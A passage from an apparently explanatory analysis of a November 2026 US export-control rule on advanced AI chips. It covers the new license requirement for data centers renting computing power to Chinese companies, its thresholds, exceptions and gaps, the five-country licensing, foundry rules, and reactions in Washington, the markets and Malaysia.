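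BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, along with the country caps. It also deleted several license exceptions and ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. American companies no longer face a control written specifically for sending the weights of unpublished models abroad.

BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement with the older one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This fixed the defect that had caused so much trouble in the spring of 2026, and the license requirement for sending an H100 to China is again based on a list of country groups.

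Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survive, and both have a job to do in the new system.

The first provision the rule keeps is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS dropped the worldwide license requirement but still needs this reach because the new restriction on renting applies to data centers wherever they are. For example, a factory in Taiwan might make chips for a data center in Japan that will rent them to Tencent. An ordinary sale to Japan needs no license. BIS can require one in this case only because the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule makes the chips subject to US export law.

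The second is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which covers chips that a company needs for development, production or storage. Malaysia is one of the world's main centers for packaging and testing chips. Without this exception, a chip company might have needed a license to have its own products packaged there once BIS required licenses for Malaysia.

### The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

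The most important new provision, § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the person doing so knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million total processing performance (TPP).

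An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit falls at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s

or roughly 95 servers. With Blackwell chips at 36,000 TPP each, it falls at 333 chips, which fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

A customer who stays under this limit can't train a frontier model in any reasonable time. 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, a realistic rate for a well-run cluster, would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the old control on model weights. Smaller models are still possible. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, whose processors are about as fast as the H100's. A cluster at the limit could finish that run in five months. So BIS has left room for a Chinese company to train a respectable model on rented chips, if it trains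 efficiently and can wait several months.

An early report, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly placed the restricted data centers in countries under an arms embargo. Chips bound for those countries already needed licenses. The new provision covers data centers elsewhere whose customers come from those countries.

BIS attached the requirement to the chips, not to the service of renting them out. It had said in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and the new rule does not contradict that. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS narrowed that position considerably but did not entirely abandon it. Attaching the requirement to the chips also let BIS act without waiting for the Remote Access Security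 Act, the bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. BIS has long restricted shipments based on how the buyer will use the goods, and renting them to Alibaba is one such use.

The rule changes the licensing requirement for the Malaysian-owned data center in Johor that ordered 1,000 H100s to rent to a developer in Hangzhou. In July 2025, the dealer needed no license if the developer was making a shopping assistant. Under § 744.24, the dealer now needs a license whatever the model is for, because the order comes to 15.8 million TPP.

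If the data center instead buys the chips for Malaysian customers and switches them to the Hangzhou developer a year later, the change of use counts as a transfer, and the data center itself must get the license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to somebody who had no part in the original sale. A server maker also cannot avoid the license requirement by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally do not cover foreign-made items with a small share of American content, but this exception, known as the *de minimis* rule, does not apply here.

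The dealer's liability still depends on knowledge. BIS expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau.

### Linked data centers and other ways around the limit

To keep companies from avoiding the limit on each data center by spreading chips across several, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a unit. If the Johor company puts 500 H100s in each of two buildings and joins them by fiber, it has one cluster of 15.8 million TPP under the rule. If the two sites run separately, each provides only 7.9 million TPP and neither is over the limit.

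Large cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way, so a literal reading of "linked" could cover sites across a whole continent. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also says companies should comment on the threshold and the aggregation method.

The preamble leaves unclear whether BIS counts customers separately, because it refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in others to computing power for "companies". The difference matters if, for example, four unrelated Chinese game studios each rent 200 H100s from the same data center. Each studio would be far below the threshold of 12 million TPP, but together they would use 12.7 million. A careful operator would assume that BIS adds their computing power together, since the threshold is for "aggregate" performance.

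The definition is less effective when a customer rents from several companies. A developer in Hangzhou could rent 700 H100s from a company in Johor, 700 from another in Tokyo and 700 from a third in Frankfurt. The data centers are not linked, and their owners may not know of one another. Training a single model across the three sites would be slow and difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But the developer could easily run finished models on them or train three smaller models at once.

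The rule also appears to leave a gap inside the United States. The license requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that stays in a Virginia data center undergoes none of these, so a Chinese company that rents it remotely seems to fall outside the control. BIS does describe the provision as one about "overseas" data centers. This distinction has some logic, because American authorities can readily inspect a data center in Virginia, but a model trained there is as useful to its owner as one trained in Johor.

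BIS will consider license applications for such rentals case by case. This is more lenient than its policy toward Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. An Alibaba subsidiary that applies for H200s for its own data center in Kuala Lumpur faces a presumption of denial, whereas a Malaysian company that wants to rent the same chips to Alibaba does not. The difference makes some sense, because the Malaysian company can cut off Alibaba's access. The practical effect will depend on what BIS approves, and the agency had not announced any decisions by early December 2026.

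### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". These are the programs an online shop uses to choose which products to show a customer, or a social media company uses to choose the next video. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI.

The exception is valuable to some of the largest Chinese customers. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, runs recommender systems at a very large scale, and Alibaba's shopping sites depend on them. Without an exception, BIS would have had to decide whether to license the computers used by some of the world's most popular apps.

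But the exception depends on what the chips are used for, which can change within an hour. Suppose ByteDance rents 5,000 H100s in Indonesia and tells the data center that it will use them all to recommend videos. If it moves 1,000 of them to training a chatbot, those chips alone provide 15.8 million TPP. The data center may not be able to detect the change. It could look for a shift in the workload, which is steadier for recommending videos than for training a large model, or inspect the chips if its contract allows. Neither is easy for a provider that has promised its customers privacy.

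The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to tell apart, because companies increasingly build recommenders with the same techniques as large language models. A model that understands videos well enough to recommend them can do other things with them too. An operator relying on the exception would be wise to get the customer's description of the work in writing and keep checking it.

### The deadline for existing rentals

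BIS gave data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions".

All the large rentals reported in the press are far over the limit. Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese provider Datasection come to 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 in Indonesia come to about 83 million, or seven times the threshold. Unless the customers use the chips for recommender systems, the operators need licenses to continue these contracts. Morrison Foerster addresses how the deadline and the recommender exception interact as a separate question.

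Operators have to obtain the license by then, not just apply for it. An operator that applied in the first week could still miss the deadline if BIS were slow. BIS is a small agency, and the rule gives it a lot of new work.

The only threat attached to the deadline is that BIS may restrict what the data center can buy in the future. This is unusual, because elsewhere in the EAR acting without a required license is a violation, and BIS can seek a penalty. The difference is probably because an operator who continues an old contract does not export, reexport or transfer anything. Its chips have been in the same building, doing the same work for the same customer, since before the rule existed. It would be difficult to fine such a company for an unlicensed transfer, but BIS can easily refuse to let it have the next generation of Nvidia chips, which for most operators is a worse punishment than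 a fine.

On May 31, BIS allowed "bona fide" operators to continue "until further notice". The November rule ended that permission for data centers with large Chinese customers.

### The five countries

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS went back to its simplest method, a license requirement based on destination. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

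The four Asian countries are unsurprising choices because they appear so often in the smuggling cases. Brazil is harder to explain, because none of the big American prosecutions has involved it. TikTok's plan for a very large data center in northeastern Brazil may have drawn attention to the country. Japan is not on the list, even though the Supermicro case involved a Japanese company.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the license if the seller reports the transaction. So Google can send 20,000 Blackwell chips to its own data center in Malaysia without applying to BIS. A Malaysian bank needs a license to buy 20, and so does a Japanese cloud company buying chips for a site in Malaysia, even though BIS would let it buy any number for a site in Osaka.

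The exclusion covers only the requirement based on destination. If Google rented more than 12 million TPP of those chips to ByteDance, a Chinese company, for training, § 744.24 would apply to Google as it does to anyone else.

BIS also warned governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Those countries might face US import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower place in the export control system. Foreign companies that take part could end up on the Entity List or face temporary bans on receiving American goods. Import restrictions are an unusual penalty in a rule about chips, and they are probably the most serious one for Malaysia, which sells a great many semiconductors to the United States.

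### The tighter foundry presumptions

BIS used the same rule to address a gap in the foundry due diligence rule. Under the earlier rule, a foundry could presume that a chip was a powerful AI chip and still ship it to an unknown designer in Singapore without a license.

The new requirement for five countries closes that gap in Singapore. A chip presumed to fall under 3A090.a now needs a license to go there, unless the designer belongs to an American company. BIS also gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this change affects designers that BIS has not "approved" or "authorized", and whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

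A start-up in Singapore might design a security camera chip with 10 billion transistors, an eighth as many as the H100 has. The chip is plainly not a data center processor, and under the January 2025 rule an attestation from a trusted packaging company would have been enough to show this. The start-up may now find that this route has closed and that the foundry wants a license first. In 2025 BIS had presented the due diligence procedures partly as help for foundries that had asked how to comply. The procedures now look more like an obstacle for designers in the affected countries, some of whom will have done nothing wrong.

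A front company can set up elsewhere. If a Chinese designer hides behind a firm in Mexico or Portugal, the foundry may presume that the chip is powerful and still ship it without a license, as long as it does not know who the real customer is. In August, John Moolenaar had proposed a separate worldwide requirement for foundries. BIS chose a narrower rule that applies where it has reason to be suspicious and relies on the foundry's own checks everywhere else.

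### How it compares with the AI Diffusion Rule

| Subject | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the most powerful chips need a license | Everywhere, with an exception for 18 allies and partners | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and five named countries |
| Limit on chips per country | 790 million TPP through 2027 for an ordinary middle-tier country, about 50,000 H100s | None |
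| Small orders | Up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year without a license | No such exception |
| American companies abroad | At least half of their computing power at home; at most 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group | No license in the five countries if the seller reports the sale |
| Companies from allied countries | Could qualify to build in most of the world | Need a license in the five countries |
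| Renting chips to Chinese companies | No general license requirement | License above 12 million TPP |
| Model weights | License for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Control removed |
| Foreign-made advanced chips | Covered by US export law wherever they are going | The same |

With the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS tried to control where computing power would accumulate, on the theory that a large enough cluster is a risk in itself. Its November 2026 rule focuses instead on who will use the chips. A data center in India with 100,000 H100s and no Chinese customers would have run into the caps under the first rule, but its purchases would concern BIS little under the second.

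The American cloud companies gain the most from the change. To qualify for universal status under the AI Diffusion Rule, they would have had to limit the percentage of their worldwide computing power that they placed in any one country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions also included 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Now the companies have no ceiling in Malaysia or Brazil, and the seller handles the paperwork.

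Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce called overly bureaucratic. A single server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,592, less than half a percent of what the old exception for small orders would have let a university in Kuala Lumpur receive each year. To use such a server now, the university must wait for BIS to grant a license or rent from an American company nearby.

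The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule was supposed to help American companies sell chips before Huawei did. The new rule serves that aim in most of the world, because buyers outside the restricted countries need no license. But in Malaysia, where the government has been considering Huawei's Ascend chips for a national project, the rule gives local buyers who are tired of waiting for licenses a new reason to consider buying from Huawei.

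### The dispute over past rentals

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made "a series of significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely.

If the sellers needed licenses for those chips and didn't have them, General Prohibition 10 could apply to the data centers that run them and the banks that financed them. The five-year period for bringing a case has not expired.

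BIS's best argument rests on the word "for" in the older requirement. Since 2023, a license has been required for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country, and BIS used the same word in its May 31 guidance. If a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H100s only because a developer in Hangzhou has agreed to rent all of them, the chips are arguably for the developer. The argument is stronger if the developer paid for the servers in advance or chose the server model.

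For ordinary rentals, though, the lawyers who doubt this have the better case. BIS had told cloud providers in writing that their service was outside the EAR, and it did not withdraw that advice while it wrote three rounds of chip controls. The new rule also supports the lawyers, because BIS calls § 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not already cover these rentals. If every large rental to a Chinese company had been illegal since 2023, BIS would not have needed a threshold of 12 million TPP, and it would be very strange to offer the offenders 90 days to apply for a license.

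Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act in Congress had read the law the same way.

BIS may not intend to prosecute anyone over this. But an operator in Johor that has to decide by February whether to apply for a license will notice that it must describe its business to the agency that enforces the rules, and that the agency suggests this business may have been unlawful from the start. The May 31 assurance did not clearly say that honest operators would not be penalized for past conduct. Such a statement would probably bring in more applications.

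### Reactions in Washington and in the market

Moolenaar welcomed the rule on the day of its release. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is roughly the policy for Blackwell chips. It is less true of the H200, for which BIS has approved licenses worth about $10 billion to buyers in China. The rule also allows for case-by-case consideration of large rentals, which does not quite amount to "not for sale" either.

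Industry reacted more anxiously. Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had generally expected some of the changes but not others, and that the unexpected ones would have major implications for many industries. It advised data center operators, chip designers and foundries to review their contracts and consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations. In response to the rule, large Chinese technology companies moved spending from Nvidia to domestic suppliers.

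Investors in Malaysia were the first to sell. On November 17, shares in MN Holdings, which builds infrastructure for data centers, fell by as much as 19 percent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A fall within a single day is better evidence of fear than of lost business, but investors had reason to worry. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and nobody could yet say how much of that depended on Chinese tenants.

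### Malaysia's answer

The Malaysian government quickly accepted the rule. On November 18, the day before it took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said the rule would give investors "clear direction".

The rule was not yet clear to Johari, who said Malaysia would ask Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the provisions on serving third parties, and would then inform all 117 approved data center projects. Companies also found it unclear, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support. Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence for the accusation behind the rule, that tenants of its data centers had reexported chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said,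 adding that he wanted to see shipping manifests before acting.

According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia could accept a condition requiring American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said it would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump the same thing, he said, at the ASEAN summit in Manila.

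Anwar's remarks do not match the rule very well, because BIS restricted chips arriving in Malaysian data centers and he was talking about chips leaving Malaysian factories. He may have been describing a separate demand in the trade negotiations, or he may have confused the two. He gave no sign of resisting the license requirement itself, and said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

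The same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysian officials could not enforce the rules without knowing who was importing Nvidia chips, so he had asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The permit Malaysia introduced in July 2025 covers American AI chips leaving the country and produces no record of those coming in. The government could act against companies it knew by name. In November, Washington put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia ordered its data centers not to host, lease to or do any other business with them.

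BIS will soon have much of the list Johari wants. Under the November rule, sellers have to report what they ship to American companies in Malaysia and apply for a license to ship to nearly anyone else there. But BIS generally keeps license applications confidential, so it would first have to decide to share them. The list would also begin in November 2026, so it would omit every chip that reached Malaysia while BIS was not enforcing a license requirement there.
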